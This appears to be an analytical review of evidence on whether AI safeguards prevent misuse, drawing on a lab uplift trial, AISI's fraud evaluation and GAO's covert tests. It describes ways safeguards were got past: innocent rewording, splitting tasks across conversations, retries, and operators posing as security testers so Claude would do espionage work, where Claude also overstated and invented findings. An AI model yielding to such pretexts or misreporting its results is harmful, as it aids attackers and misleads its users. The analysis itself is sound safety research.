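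|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Pipetting | 78% | 82% |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% |

Only five people in the internet group and four in the AI group completed all three core tasks. None of the differences in the table was statistically significant, though cell culture came close, with a p-value of 0.059. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, significantly more of the AI group succeeded at cell culture (80%, compared with 63% of the internet group). The AI group also got further through the tasks, and had more people finish than the internet group did on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

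The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. Because so few did, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, warns in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, that one or two lucky participants could have changed the main result. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6.

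But the trial is evidence against a benefit as large as the one found in on-screen tasks. An odds ratio of 4.16 would have raised the internet group's 6.6% success rate to about 23% in the AI group, or 17 to 18 people instead of four. That is 3.4 times the internet group's rate, which is above the confidence interval's upper limit of 2.6 for the main outcome.

Safeguards probably don't explain the laboratory trial's weaker result, because its models ran without safety classifiers. The paper doesn't discuss whether the models still refused some requests because of their training, so participants may not have had completely unrestricted help. Still, the benefit was larger in the study that left safeguards in place than in the one that removed at least some of them, so the tasks evidently mattered much more than the safeguards.

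### Why the screen and the bench can differ

To carry out a procedure, a novice needs manual skill and the ability to notice when something looks wrong, as well as correct answers to questions. Participants in both groups, with and without AI, named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single chatbot, perhaps because a video shows movements that are hard to describe in text. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

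The on-screen questions were also easier to put to a chatbot. Experts had written them with the relevant details and often a list of possible answers, so a novice could paste in the whole question. In the laboratory, participants received a goal and had to work out what to ask. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, even though photographs might have helped a model find the problem. However, heavier use of AI did not predict success at cell culture, so asking more questions would probably not have helped.

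Time may have mattered too. The control group for the on-screen tasks had hours to find an answer, and its scores mostly stayed flat. The internet group for the laboratory tasks had eight weeks and unlimited attempts, and could learn from earlier failures. Some of its members may have eventually found what a chatbot would have explained on the first day. Among participants who succeeded at cell culture, those with AI tended to succeed sooner.

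The models also gave bad advice, so physical skill is only part of the explanation. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the AI group's conversations and notebooks for the molecular cloning task. Participants had to choose suitable pieces of DNA from a list, which is done on a computer and needs no manual skill. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having requested the right ones, but many had also requested several extra pieces and then used the wrong ones. In their final attempts, 27 people used a wrong combination and four more used the wrong method.

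That left 29 people who could have succeeded, and 12 of them did. The success rate for the hands-on part might be as high as 41%, rather than the 21% suggested by the original count. The others might have succeeded less often, since people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. Even so, about half of those who requested materials failed at something that a good enough chatbot could have got right.

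This makes the gap between novices' results on screen and in the laboratory seem less likely to last. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with poorly written questions. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift. Better models would let more people get far enough for hands-on skills such as pipetting to be the main difficulty, though they would not teach those skills.

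### What it is worth to block the text

If a project needs both a correct plan and the skill to carry it out, withholding the plan prevents harm only among people who have the skill. Suppose a chatbot raises the chance of a correct plan from 20% to 70%. If one person in ten with a correct plan can carry it out, the chatbot raises the success rate from 2% to 7%, and blocking all its help would prevent five successes in 100 attempts. If eight in ten can carry it out, the success rate rises from 16% to 56%, and blocking the help would prevent 40.

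Text-based safeguards should therefore matter most against someone who is competent in a laboratory but lacks a particular piece of knowledge. Neither study tested such people, who are rarer than complete novices and many of whom could find the knowledge elsewhere. A harm that takes place entirely on a computer may have no physical step to limit success, so the on-screen results are probably the better guide there.

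The laboratory trial also gives a rough limit on what refusals could have prevented in mid-2025. For the three core tasks, the confidence interval for AI's effect on the success rate runs from a decrease of 10 percentage points to an increase of 7. If the models were effectively unrestricted, perfect safeguards would probably have prevented no more than about 7 successes per 100 novices over eight weeks, and perhaps none. This limit applies only to these tasks and models, and to people with a laboratory already set up for them.

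It would be risky to assume that limit will last. In a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's co-authors argues that such trials could underestimate real capabilities, because many participants are slow to learn how to use AI and outside developers need months to build tools around a new model. The co-author also recommends that companies develop safeguards before a trial shows they are urgently needed, since building and testing them takes time. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

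### A trial that would isolate refusals

A trial of refusals would need at least three groups doing the same tasks. One would use only the internet, one would use a model with its normal safeguards, and one would use the same model without trained refusals or classifiers. Comparing the two AI groups would measure the effect of the safeguards.

The tasks would have to trigger the safeguards, but nobody should help volunteers with a real weapon. The researchers could choose harmless tasks and set the safeguards to treat them as forbidden, as Nikolić and colleagues did when they made models refuse mathematics. The researchers would need to check that the model refused the harmless tasks about as consistently as it refuses dangerous ones.

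Participants in the guarded group should be free to retry, reword, split up the task and combine answers, with a bonus for success to encourage them to persist. The researchers should log every refusal, what the person did next and how long it took. Another group could use the guarded model and several competitors' models, including an open-weight one. If that group did as well as people with the unrestricted model, one company's refusals would be preventing little, even if they worked well on its own product.

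Recruiting enough participants would be a serious obstacle. By the statistical standard Hong and colleagues used to plan their trial, distinguishing a 30% success rate from a 40% one would take about 390 people per group. At success rates as low as those in their laboratory, distinguishing 5% from 7% would take about 2,400 per group. Tracking progress through each step would help, as would on-screen tasks, where each person can attempt many questions.

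Money may be less of a problem than it seems. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, but METR's post describes most of this as fixed, so giving participants another model is straightforward. A separate group would still need additional participants, unless the existing groups became smaller. Staffing the trial is harder, since the first one took a team of four more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was running, so a trial of refusals might report on safeguards the company had already replaced. The post suggests running such trials about twice a year, with faster tests in between.

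## Two government tests with different results

In 2026 two governments published tests of whether AI models would help with serious crimes. The tests used different methods, which may explain why their results seem to contradict each other. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) sent fixed questions and scored every response, and it reported in February that most models gave little practical help with fraud. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, kept asking four popular chatbots until it had a plan for an attack from each. It reported in November that all four plans were workable.

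### Twelve fixed questions

*A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 14 models on three crimes: romance scams, CEO scams and identity theft. In a romance scam, a criminal wins the trust of someone on a dating site and then asks for money. In a CEO scam, the criminal poses as an executive and persuades an employee to transfer funds or share sensitive information. Identity theft means using someone else's personal data, often to take over their accounts. Law enforcement and policy experts helped the researchers choose crimes that are common and costly. Romance fraud alone costs people in the UK about £106 million a year.

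The researchers divided each crime into six stages, from planning it to reaching more victims. For each stage they wrote an opening question and a follow-up that asked for more detail, making a sequence of 12 questions. They wrote separate sequences for a criminal with few technical skills, one who could program, and an organised group. Each sequence had two wordings, one openly criminal and one that gave an innocent reason for wanting the same information. The researchers combined these with various model settings and some simple jailbreaks to make 20,088 evaluations. They ran each one five times and collected about 100,000 responses.

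Every model received the same prewritten follow-ups regardless of its responses, even if it refused the opening question. This made the comparison between models fair, but a real operator would have reacted to a refusal.

### How the scoring worked

An AI model, GPT-4.1, did most of the scoring, grading each response from 1 to 6 on two scales. *Actionability* is how close the response comes to something a criminal could use immediately. *Information access* is how much it improves on what a person could find with a web search. Experts helped to design the scoring and define each level, and they graded a sample of responses themselves.

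GPT-4.1's agreement with the experts was 0.72 for actionability and 0.79 for information access, where 1 is perfect agreement. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.85 for actionability and 0.76 for information access. GPT-4.1 was therefore about as reliable as another expert on information access and probably somewhat less reliable on actionability.

The table groups the six levels into three. The middle row is what remains after subtracting the published shares for the other two.

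| Score | Actionability | Share of responses | Information access | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Refusal or generic information | 88.5% | Refusal, or no better than a basic search | 67.5% |
| 3 | A draft that needs more work | 5.9% | Better organised than manual research | 25.0% |
| 4–6 | Ready to use, or a working tool | 5.6% | Detailed guidance, or rarer information | 7.5% |

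Mai and colleagues concluded that the models offered relatively minimal uplift for fraud. However, nobody in the study searched the web. The experts judged from experience what a search would have found, which the researchers list as a limitation. Fraud specialists know what to look for and where, so they may underestimate how long a beginner would take to find the same material.

The information scores are also less reassuring than the actionability scores. Almost a third of responses were better than a basic search, mostly because they organised the information more efficiently. That can save an operator time even if every fact is already public.

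### Models without safeguards

Two of the 14 models were open-weight models retrained to remove their refusals. They gave ready-to-use material in 22.5% of responses, about four times the overall rate. When the questions were worded innocently, one of them, a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters, had the highest average actionability score, at 3.26, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, at 1.45.

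AISI's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, a short summary of the study, reports that the most useful responses came almost entirely from open-weight models with weak safeguards or none. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's figures. The two stripped models ran in only one setting each, so they supplied about 6.5% of all responses. With 22.5% of their responses ready to use, they would account for only about a quarter of the ready-to-use material. The other models must have produced the rest, in about 4.4% of their responses. Some of those were also open-weight models, but they would have had to be far more helpful than the stripped ones to account for nearly all of the rest.

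The summary also concludes that safety training, not capability, determines the risk. The comparison suggests that safety training matters a great deal, but it can't rule out that capability matters too. Mai and colleagues did not test either stripped model against the same model with its refusals intact. Both stripped models were also fairly small, so the study doesn't show what a leading model would contribute to fraud if it never refused. On information access, Mistral Medium, an ordinary commercial model, had the highest average score at 3.11, while the stripped Llama model scored 2.85.

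An operator who wants a draft scam message can therefore download a model that will write one, so a refusal from Claude would prevent little harm. Refusals by stronger models would matter more if those models could help a fraudster in ways the free ones can't, but the study doesn't settle whether they can.

The overall averages, including the 88.5%, also depend on which models and questions the researchers included. They ran several models at different levels of reasoning effort, and 17 of the 30 settings they list use versions of Claude. Operators can choose the most helpful model they know of, so the 88.5% understates what they could get.

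### The effect of wording

The innocent wording raised the average actionability score by 0.86 points and the information score by 1.20. For identity theft, the information score rose from 1.25, close to the score for refusing everything, to 2.39. Mai and colleagues think the models recognised openly criminal technical requests but were less restrictive when the same requests looked like legitimate security work. The models helped slightly more with openly criminal requests about the other two frauds, which rely more on persuasion than technical skill.

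Mai and colleagues split the task into the same 12 steps in both versions and changed only the stated purpose. The result therefore measures how much the models relied on a person's stated reason for asking, although Mai and colleagues describe it as the effect of decomposition. Measuring the effect of splitting the task would also require a version in which the operator asked for everything at once.

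Asking all 12 questions in one conversation may have made the models more cautious. One model refused a question in one run because the earlier questions had formed a suspicious pattern, but in another run it answered the same question with technical details and noted that they could be misused. An operator could therefore get more answers by retrying and by starting new conversations. Isak and Dressman, for example, had more success when they put the parts of a task into separate conversations.

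The simple jailbreaks had no measurable effect, but Mai and colleagues warn against concluding that the models would resist better ones. Among the models that could reason before answering, longer reasoning was associated with more help for the criminal.

### Four covert tests

GAO's investigators changed their approach when a chatbot refused, which the British script did not allow. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how they tested the four most widely used chatbots, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, in the spring of 2026 without telling the companies beforehand. Experts helped them choose two scenarios, an attack meant to kill many people and an attack meant to damage the economy. They randomly assigned two chatbots to each scenario and published the results without saying which chatbot was which.

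Each of the four chatbots supplied a plan in less than 12 hours, and three also suggested when to carry it out. In every test, safeguards refused requests, removed information or suspended the account, and the investigators got past them with common techniques. GAO's table of results combines these three responses into one category, so it doesn't show how many accounts the companies suspended.

One company later discussed more than 300 of the investigators' prompts with GAO. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), the company said that about a third had received harmless answers, a third had been refused and a third had been redirected towards something less harmful. Kevin Walsh, who directs technology audits at GAO, said this was "almost showing off their safeguards". But the investigators still got the information they wanted,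 so Walsh concluded that the safeguards hadn't worked.

A test that scored each request separately would have counted about 200 successful defences out of 300, yet the investigators still obtained a plan. The company's three categories include no harmful answers, though the figures are rough and second-hand and may omit a few. If they omit none, the plan must have come from answers that the company considered harmless on their own, or from redirections that revealed more than the company realised.

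ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that the investigators ran the test only once on each of the four chatbots. Even if each test had a 50% chance of success, all four would succeed about one time in 16, so the true success rate could be well below 100%. The results show that a persistent person can get past these safeguards, but they can't show how often or rank the four products.

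### Would the plans have worked?

The investigators couldn't carry out the plans, so they asked experts which parts were safe to check. They then researched the details, visited the locations and interviewed specialists, including a commander in a big-city fire department. The specialists thought the methods would work.

The visits turned up some mistakes. One plan put roads in the wrong place and another overlooked an obstruction, according to *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026, Associated Press). GAO still judged all four plans sufficient. This is reasonable for mistakes that anyone would notice on arrival, because an operator could correct them as the investigators did. A mistake in the technical instructions would be harder for a novice to find, and the specialists' opinion is the main evidence that the plans were sound in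 this respect.

Their opinion doesn't show that a beginner could follow the plans. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, people with chatbots had plenty of written guidance, but most still failed at the practical work. According to ABC News, authorities say that gunmen in Florida and Canada used AI to plan shootings, while Anthropic disclosed that users in Yemen had tried and failed to build missiles with its model's help. When a harmful project requires little practical skill, a bad plan or a clumsy operator has fewer chances to fail.

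### What the companies replied

All four companies said that their products had improved since the tests. Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models. OpenAI acknowledged that work remained, and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it worked on safety with each release.

Anthropic gave the most substantial reply. It did not dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content from an AI system, but said it couldn't verify GAO's findings. It also objected to the comparison between models. According to FedScoop, the company uses several layers of safeguards because it assumes that somebody can get past any one of them.

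Newer models may well be safer, but nobody can confirm that from these tests. GAO has not published its prompts, so outsiders can't repeat the tests on the current versions. GAO could repeat them itself, which would show whether the same investigators now needed more time. Senator Maggie Hassan, who asked for the investigation, plans to hold hearings on AI risks in January.

### Available information and uplift

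GAO's tests show that the information was available through the chatbots. They don't measure uplift, because GAO's summary describes no comparison group that tried to make the same plans with only a search engine.

According to the web page for GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the information "wasn't new", but the chatbots assembled it within hours instead of weeks or months. This is the nearest thing to a comparison, and the page gives no source for the estimate. If the estimate is right, the uplift is mostly a large saving of time. But a good researcher with a search engine might have needed only a few days, which would make the saving much smaller.

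Hassan said that a terrorist could log on and have a concrete plan in less than 12 hours, but GAO says the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience. The investigators could consult experts and may have known more than most people about getting past safeguards. But they relied on common techniques, which an operator would not have needed to invent.

### Why the results differ

The two tests defined success so differently that the same chatbot could have produced both results. Suppose a model gives ready-to-use material in 4.4% of its responses, the rate for the ordinary models in AISI's study. By AISI's measure, this model rarely helps criminals. But someone who sent it 300 prompts would receive about 13 useful responses and could ignore the rest, so GAO would report that the model had supplied the material.

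This calculation assumes that useful responses are spread evenly, and they probably aren't. The model might help readily with one stage of a crime and never with another, so an operator could end up with 13 versions of the same information. A person who adapts can notice this and ask about whatever is missing, whereas a fixed script can't, and it also wastes questions on information the model has already given.

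Adapting probably also helps because each refusal gives a person some information about what triggered it, which they can use in the next attempt. In the British study, one change of wording raised every model's scores, even though the script did not adapt to each model's responses. Investigators who could try many wordings and keep the best one would presumably have gained more.

The tests also covered different harms, but this is less likely to explain the gap. Companies have good reason to guard against mass-casualty attacks at least as strictly as against romance scams, so we would expect GAO's investigators to have had the harder task, all else being equal. The public chatbots GAO tested may also have been more heavily protected. AISI's researchers could change the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, which users of an ordinary app can't normally do. Cantor and colleagues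 found that apps gave far fewer direct answers to high-risk questions than developer interfaces did.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as help. Suppose a chatbot quickly arranges public facts into a clear plan. AISI's scale could give that response a 3 for information access, one level above a basic search. GAO regards the time saved as dangerous. Both judgements can be reasonable, because saving a few weeks matters more to someone planning a single attack than a better-organised answer does to a fraudster who already has a working script.

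Another difference is that AISI's newest models were from 2025, while GAO used those the companies offered in spring 2026. More capable models can write better plans, but stronger safeguards can make those plans harder to get, so it isn't clear which way the age difference affected the results.

A fairer comparison would give GAO's investigators 12 hours with AISI's fraud scenarios and score the best material they collected on AISI's scale. A second group would attempt the same tasks with only a search engine. Mai and colleagues recommend using both expert attackers and human comparisons in future work. Until someone runs such a test, AISI's figures are best read as showing what a careless or impatient criminal would get from a typical model, and GAO's as showing what a persistent one can eventually get.

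### Is a delay of a few hours protection?

The investigators finished within 12 hours, but they would have spent some of that time writing prompts and reading answers even if the chatbots had never refused. GAO did not time the same task on a model without safeguards, so 12 hours is only an upper limit on the delay the safeguards caused.

How much harm a delay prevents depends on how long people persist, as in the model by Clymer and colleagues. The table assumes that a plan would take one hour without refusals and 12 hours with them, a difference chosen to favor the safeguards. It uses invented figures for persistence and assumes that people are equally likely to give up at any moment.

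| Average time before giving up | Still trying after 1 hour | Still trying after 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 61% | 0.2% |
| 2 working days | 94% | 47% |
| 20 working days | 99% | 93% |

The refusals would stop nearly everyone who acts on a passing impulse, about half of those who would try for a couple of days, and very few of those who would try for a month. Someone preparing a mass-casualty attack is more likely to be in the last group, although not everyone who asks a chatbot about violence is that committed.

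Even the delayed plan could save an operator a lot of time. If researching it without AI would take four working weeks, or 160 hours, a chatbot that never refused would save 159 hours and the one with safeguards would save 148. The refusals would have reduced the time saved by only about 7%. By this measure, Walsh is right that the safeguards didn't work, at least against the people GAO worries about most.

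For fraud, the result depends on whether the delay recurs. A criminal who spends 12 hours getting a good script and then uses it on thousands of victims is barely delayed. If the chatbot refused again for every new victim, the same safeguard could make the scheme unprofitable. But the criminal could avoid this by reusing the script or switching to a model with its safeguards removed, which is another reason to expect less from refusals against fraud.

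Refusals could still protect people if they led a company to act before the operator carried out an attack. One company counted about 100 refusals in response to the investigators' prompts. That many requests for help with an attack should be a clear warning, and an attacker with a plan may still need days or weeks to prepare. If the company reviewed the account during that time and alerted the police, the safeguards could prevent the attack even though they had failed to withhold the plan.

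GAO's table of results records that safeguards responded and that the investigators got past them, but not whether any company passed the conversations to a human reviewer or would have contacted the authorities. A covert test could measure this if the investigators waited after getting the plan and recorded how long each company took to react. An immediate ban would achieve little if the operator opened another account and nobody investigated the first.

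## People who select and edit: propaganda and hacking campaigns

GAO's investigators kept only the answers that helped them, but nobody measured how much this selection added. An older experiment measured it for propaganda. Companies' accounts of real campaigns also describe how people work with a model over weeks or months.

### Keeping the best of three articles

In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) started with six short articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns, probably run for Iran or Russia. For each topic, they gave GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, a sentence or two stating the original article's main point, along with three unrelated propaganda articles as examples of style. GPT-3 wrote three articles per topic, or 18 in all.

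In December 2021, 8,221 US adults rated their agreement with six claims, including one that Western sanctions had caused a shortage of medical supplies in Syria. Each person rated four of the claims without reading anything about them, and the other two after reading an article.

| What people had read | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing on the topic | 24.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
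| Any of the 18 GPT-3 articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3 articles, minus two that never made the claim | 45.6% |
| GPT-3 articles from an improved prompt | 46.4% |
| Improved prompt, best of three articles on each topic | 52.7% |

Discarding the two articles that did not make the intended point closed about half of the gap between GPT-3 and the original propaganda, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. Improving the prompt worked about as well. The researchers stated the claim plainly and corrected the English in the example articles, as a fluent speaker might. They did not edit the finished articles, but a real propagandist could do that too.

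Improving the prompt and keeping the best article raised agreement by 28 percentage points over the control group, compared with 19 for unselected articles. Goldstein and colleagues used the survey results to identify the best articles, but a propagandist would have to guess or pay for a survey. Some articles also score highest by luck. The study used at least 42 articles, so each had fewer than 400 readers on average. With samples that small, picking the top scorer from three equally good articles would add about 2 points, roughly a third of the gain from picking the best. The increase in agreement from 43.5% to 45.6% is a more realistic measure of simple selection, because it only requires someone to read each article and check that it makes the intended point.

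These figures are now mainly of historical interest because GPT-3 was far weaker than current models, which probably miss the point less often and so give a person fewer drafts to discard. The experiment also involved no refusals, but a person who already generates several drafts and keeps one can discard a refusal like any other unusable draft.

### Good text still needs readers

The researchers showed the articles to the people in the experiment, but a propagandist has to find an audience. Refusing to write the text doesn't affect that part of the work.

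Later research suggests that AI makes it easier to produce propaganda. *Generative propaganda* (2025) found that a state-backed website published more articles on a wider range of subjects after it adopted AI tools. In an experiment with 697 people, summarised in *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, participants couldn't tell GPT-3's tweets from those of real users. They were also slightly worse at recognising false tweets when GPT-3 had written them. But DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, considers it an open question whether such campaigns change public opinion.

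Distribution seems to matter more than wording. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a batch of AI-generated social media posts in which some received tens of thousands of views and others almost none. The difference apparently depended mostly on how popular the posting account was.

### Hours of machine work, minutes of human work

Selection took a different form in the hacking campaign described in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which used the company's programming tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The group broke into a handful of them.

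People chose the targets and approved the main decisions, such as when to move from scouting to attack and which stolen data to keep. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, it spent 1 to 4 hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, it spent 2 to 6 hours going through a database, and the human review took 5 to 20 minutes.

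The operators claimed to be security professionals doing defensive tests, and their software divided the attack into tasks that each looked routine. Anthropic says the group had to convince Claude to take part, so Claude's safety training evidently made some pretence necessary. But Anthropic doesn't say how many requests Claude refused or estimate how long the refusals delayed anyone. If the same story kept working, the delay came mostly once, as in Clymer and colleagues' model, rather than with every answer.

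Claude's mistakes also slowed the operators down. It often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. It reported login details that didn't work, and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check its results carefully, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The delay may have been small, though, because the review times in the two examples are short and anyone can test a stolen password by trying to log in. The group was also skilled, so it could probably recognise more of the errors than a novice could.

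The group's sustained activity eventually triggered an alarm. Over the next ten days, Anthropic traced the campaign, banned accounts as it found them, and notified victims and the authorities. By then some of the break-ins had succeeded, and the group had apparently passed its access to other teams. The bans could not undo those break-ins, so the warnings to victims may have prevented more harm than the bans did.

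The method has since spread. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, reports similar operations by governments, criminals and lone individuals. Publicly available software now reproduces much of the set-up. One Russian espionage group automated part of the selection, using AI agents to check whether security products had detected its malware and to revise any that had been detected.

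Detection has weaknesses too. In one of the criminal cases, attackers stole a company's access key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks. Requests made with a stolen key appear to come from a legitimate customer, so a monitor that evaluates each account's requests together could mix the attackers' requests with months of legitimate ones.

### A fake research centre and seven fake journalists

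In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* that it had banned accounts behind two influence campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. People did most of the work in the Russian campaign. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the operators ran a fake research organisation in Latin America and recruited local staff, who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. The staff wrote much of what the organisation published.

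The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). They also used it to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of these circulated online, and at least some of the campaign's false claims spread far enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials.

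The campaign's widest reach came from a hoax in Peru. The operators said they had posed as an education authority and persuaded schools to hold events featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. A Polish news story followed, and a Polish member of the European Parliament responded to it. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the campaign 5 on a six-point scale of impact, the first it had disrupted at that level. But the hoax relied on a fake email address and on schools believing the message, and none of these news accounts says that ChatGPT wrote the message. OpenAI also found that the operators had taken credit for events they had nothing to do with, so their reports are weak evidence of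 what the campaign achieved.

ChatGPT contributed more directly to the Iranian campaign. Its operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long articles about the conflict between the US and Iran and to write pitches to editors. About a dozen outlets, one with almost 2 million Facebook followers, published or republished nearly 100 of the articles. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which drew little attention. OpenAI rated the articles 4 for impact and the comments 2, so the same people using the same model did much better when they got editors to publish their work.

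None of the three news accounts mentions a refusal in either campaign. The bans cut off the accounts, but the earliest Iranian article that OpenAI found dates from July 2025, about 15 months before the announcement. The bans also didn't remove the published articles. When NPR reported the story, one outlet had taken down its fake author pages, and another still had the posts online.

### Requests with nothing to refuse

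A propagandist might ask a chatbot to improve the English in an opinion article that criticises US policy towards Iran. An honest Iranian journalist might make the same request. The propagandist deceives readers by using a false name and hiding who is behind the article, and the model may have no information about either. Limiting what the answer contains doesn't help, because the content is acceptable.

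This is harder for a model to detect than a decomposition attack, because even the complete article may contain nothing that would justify a refusal.

Refusing edits that might serve propaganda would mostly affect honest people. Suppose one in 10,000 requests to edit a political article comes from a covert campaign, and a classifier catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. In a million requests, it would block 90 from campaigns and about 10,000 from honest writers. The blocked propagandists could then use another model or hire an editor.

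A model may produce only a small part of a deception. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a campaign, exposed in August 2026, in which ChatGPT wrote social media posts promoting a supposed research institute based in Israel, but not the institute's articles. OpenAI checked 36 of the articles attributed to the institute's experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, sometimes under the wrong author's name. A post recommending an article is harmless in itself, and the request for it doesn't show that the institute is a front. The operators also asked ChatGPT to hide signs that they were Russian. Such a request might be a useful warning sign, but many honest people also want to sound like native speakers.

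Polishing text still helps operators to some extent. One article on the institute's website called Germany's "traffic-light" coalition the "Svetofor coalition", from the Russian for "traffic light". A good language model would probably have corrected this. Darren Linvill, who studies influence campaigns at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had helped the Iranian operators produce writing authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, and that they would have struggled much more a few years ago. This is his judgement, and nobody has tested how many of the articles editors would have accepted without ChatGPT's help.

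Much of the work in a criminal organisation is just as ordinary. In a romance scam that OpenAI traced to Cambodia, the scammers used ChatGPT to translate messages between supervisors and staff and to analyse their accounts. In isolated cases, people asking for tax advice gave their occupation as "scammer". Refusals can be more effective when users reveal their purpose like this, but few operators need to do so to get a translation.

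### A campaign that went ahead without the model

The clearest refusal in these reports came when a user linked to Chinese law enforcement openly asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The user later had ChatGPT edit progress reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's model. The wider programme seemed to have at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on its own computers.

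The refusal prevented ChatGPT from contributing to the plan, but apparently didn't prevent the campaign. The refusal may have delayed the campaign or made it less effective, but we can't compare it with a campaign that ChatGPT had helped to plan from OpenAI's account alone. Such a large organisation could easily replace one chatbot, whereas a person working alone might have stopped.

The progress reports were more useful to OpenAI than the refusal. If ChatGPT had also refused to edit them, OpenAI would have lost much of its evidence, and the operators would have been only slightly inconvenienced. The Russian operators who wrote reports to their superiors exposed themselves in a similar way, and the investigation of the fake institute began with its AI-generated posts. Letting a suspicious user continue with routine work while investigators watch can therefore be worthwhile if the work itself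 does little harm. It would be a mistake in a hacking campaign, where a few more hours of access might mean another victim.

Investigators can also use evidence that a model answering one request doesn't have. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says the company looks at patterns of behaviour "rather than isolated model interactions". In the recent influence cases, the company compared what people typed with what appeared on websites and social media. Investigators can then see, for example, that an article that looked acceptable in a chat was published under the name of a journalist who doesn't exist.

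### Why published cases favor detection

Detection seems to have reduced harm more than refusals did in these cases, but the way companies choose cases exaggerates the difference. Companies usually learn about a campaign by detecting it and ban the accounts before publishing, so almost every case they report ends with successful detection. Someone who gives up after one refusal is unlikely to appear in these reports.

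Suppose 100 groups ask a model for help with a campaign. Refusals make 60 give up, the company catches ten, and the other 30 use the model without anyone noticing. Refusals stopped six times as many groups as detection did, but if the company reports only the ten it caught, refusals will seem to have failed every time and detection to have worked every time. The company could have published the same ten cases if refusals had stopped nobody and 90 groups had gone unnoticed.

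Companies also report only some of the campaigns they catch. Anthropic states that its 2026 cases are the "most notable and novel" and not typical misuse. This selection probably favours sophisticated groups, which are the least likely to give up after a refusal. The reports mainly cover activity on the company's own models, so the company may lose track of an operator who switches to a competitor's model or a downloaded one.

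A lack of cases is hard to interpret for the same reason. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its Fable and Mythos models during the period, and notes that safeguards greatly reduce the models' ability to do harmful cyber tasks. Those safeguards may have driven attackers away. Attackers might also have found less protected models good enough, or used Fable or Mythos without Anthropic noticing.

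None of these reports can measure uplift, because they can't show what would have happened without the model. Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work in the espionage campaign, but that doesn't mean 80% to 90% of the harm depended on Claude. The group relied mostly on standard security tools that its own hackers could have used, though they might have attacked fewer targets or taken longer. Similarly, the Russian operators could have written their own progress reports.

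Companies could learn more about refusals by randomly sampling accounts that were refused a seriously harmful request and counting how many stopped, how many reworded the request and how many eventually got useful help. The sample would include people who gave up, whom current reports mostly miss, but it would not show which of them had moved to another model.

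## Partial answers instead of refusals

A model that can't tell an operator from an honest person can give everyone a partial answer instead of refusing everyone or answering everyone in full. It can include the parts that would do little harm no matter who used them, and withhold the rest.

### Rewarding answers that are safe and useful

OpenAI adopted this approach, called safe completion, for GPT-5 in August 2025. Yuan and colleagues argue that refusing based on apparent intent fails against people who hide a harmful purpose. They argue that it also forces a company, on a subject like virology, either to refuse many honest researchers or to risk giving dangerous detail to anyone who sounds like one.

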